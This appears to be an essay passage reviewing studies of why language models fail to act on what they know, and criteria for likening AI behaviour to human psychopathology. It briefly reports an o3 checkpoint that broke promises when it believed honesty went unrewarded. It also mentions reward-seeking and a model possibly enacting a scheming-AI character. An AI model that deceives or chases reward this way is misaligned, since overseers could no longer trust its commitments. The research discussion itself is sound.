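Language models often fail to act on what they seem to know. Most of the evidence suggests that these failures come from a lack of skill rather than from competing desires, which would make them resemble human weakness of will.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) asked the model Gemma2 27B to choose among buttons with unknown payoffs by following a rule that gives extra credit to rarely tried buttons. The model worked out the right button in 87 per cent of its calculations. In those cases, it chose that button only 21 per cent of the time and the best of the buttons it had already tried 58 per cent of the time. When the researchers made it try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the rule itself. Like SpireZero's, its main failure was not exploring enough, and nothing suggests that it was attached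 to a particular button.

More reasoning often narrows the gap between knowledge and action. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested models on tasks that required an outside tool. One version of the model Qwen3 often recognised that it needed the tool but didn't use it. This happened more often than the reverse, in which it acted correctly after a wrong judgement, and the difference was about 43 percentage points. In a version trained to reason before answering, the difference was 2 points.

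In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a model moving through a simple maze. They estimated its beliefs about its position from activity inside its network, and its values from its moves. By their measure, the gap between its beliefs and its moves shrank by about 43 per cent after it reasoned. This estimate is rough, because the inferred values correctly predicted only 45 per cent of the moves after reasoning, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among the four directions. In three failures that are easier to interpret, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but then tried to walk into it, although it had no obvious reason to want to.

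A network can also contain information that the model doesn't use. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave a small language model descriptions of medical cases, and it flagged only 65 of the 144 dangerous ones. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activity ranked a dangerous case above a harmless one 98 per cent of the time. Adjusting that activity corrected at most about a quarter of the missed cases. The classifier had learned from doctors' labels, so its success doesn't show that the model recognised the danger.

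*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests three possible explanations for why a model's actions may not reflect what it knows, none of which involves a competing desire. The model may lack an ability, have it but not use it unless prompted, or have relevant information that plays no part in how it chooses actions.

Two other studies fit the idea of a competing motive somewhat better. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that a model in a maze was drawn towards a key it didn't need. The paper suggests that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, but the model may just have guessed that a key would be useful. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared the values that models stated with the dialogue they wrote in 4,941 situations. The two often conflicted, even when the models reasoned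 first. However, a model can state a value because it expects that answer, without being committed to it.

The late o3 checkpoint kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a lack of skill can't explain the times it broke its promise.

### When a machine can be compared with a person

It would still be premature to call the checkpoint's pull towards reward a craving. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, set three requirements for claiming that a machine shares a psychological process with people:

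- **Cause.** The machine's history must have produced the change. Researchers can check this by comparing the machine with an identical copy that did not have that history.
- **Alternatives.** Nothing except a process shared with people should explain the change. With a language model, the main worry is that it is reproducing what it has read about how people behave.
- **Correspondence.** The results must match one theory of the human process and not its rivals.

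Schulz and Scheuber use an experiment on GPT-4 to illustrate the problem of alternative explanations. GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading stories about traumatic events, and relaxation exercises lowered its score. Three models from other developers correctly predicted both changes when asked how a person would respond. The experiment therefore can't show whether GPT-4 was anxious or was only continuing the story plausibly.

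One suggested way to study a change produced by training is to compare the trained model with a "told copy", an untrained copy given a description of the training. If both behave the same way, the description alone may be enough to explain the result. Training may also strengthen a character the model learned earlier from text, such as a scheming AI in a novel. To test this, researchers can suppress the part of the network's activity linked to that character and see whether the behaviour remains.

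Few experiments meet these standards. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or produced comparable states in them. Only 11 fully met the requirement about cause. None of the studies of machines trained on text tested whether that text could explain the results. Three compared rival theories of a human process, but the results were inconclusive.

Højmark and colleagues' experiment meets the requirement about cause fairly well, because it compared copies of the same checkpoint whose documents taught them different things. But it did not include a told copy or test whether the late checkpoint was acting out a character it had read about. Its purpose was to measure a safety risk, not to model people, and it did not compare theories of human desire.

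Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment based on outcome devaluation that would come closer to human research. Researchers would use rewards to train one copy of an AI agent briefly and an identical copy for much longer. They would make one outcome worthless, either by removing its reward in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it no longer has value. They would then test the agent without feedback, as in the experiments with rats.

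The experiment is meant to compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour in people. The explanations would predict different results if an agent kept acting to get the worthless outcome.

| Test | Weak control by goals | Excessive habit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief and long training | Both copies keep responding | Only the copy with long training keeps responding |
| Ask which action earns which outcome | The agent's knowledge is poor | The agent's knowledge is intact |
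| Disable the network's link from cue to action | The agent still responds | The agent stops responding |

Disabling the link is the most informative test because the agent reads the same text before and after, so differences in what it has read can't explain a change in behaviour. The test works only if researchers can find separate parts of the network for habits and for pursuing goals.

Telling the agent that the outcome is worthless is the more useful version for testing whether facts can weaken a learned desire. If the agent could correctly report this news but still acted to get the outcome, it would be much closer to a person with a recalcitrant desire than SpireZero was. If it stopped, that would show it had wanted the outcome as a means to reward, but its desire for reward itself could be as strong as before.
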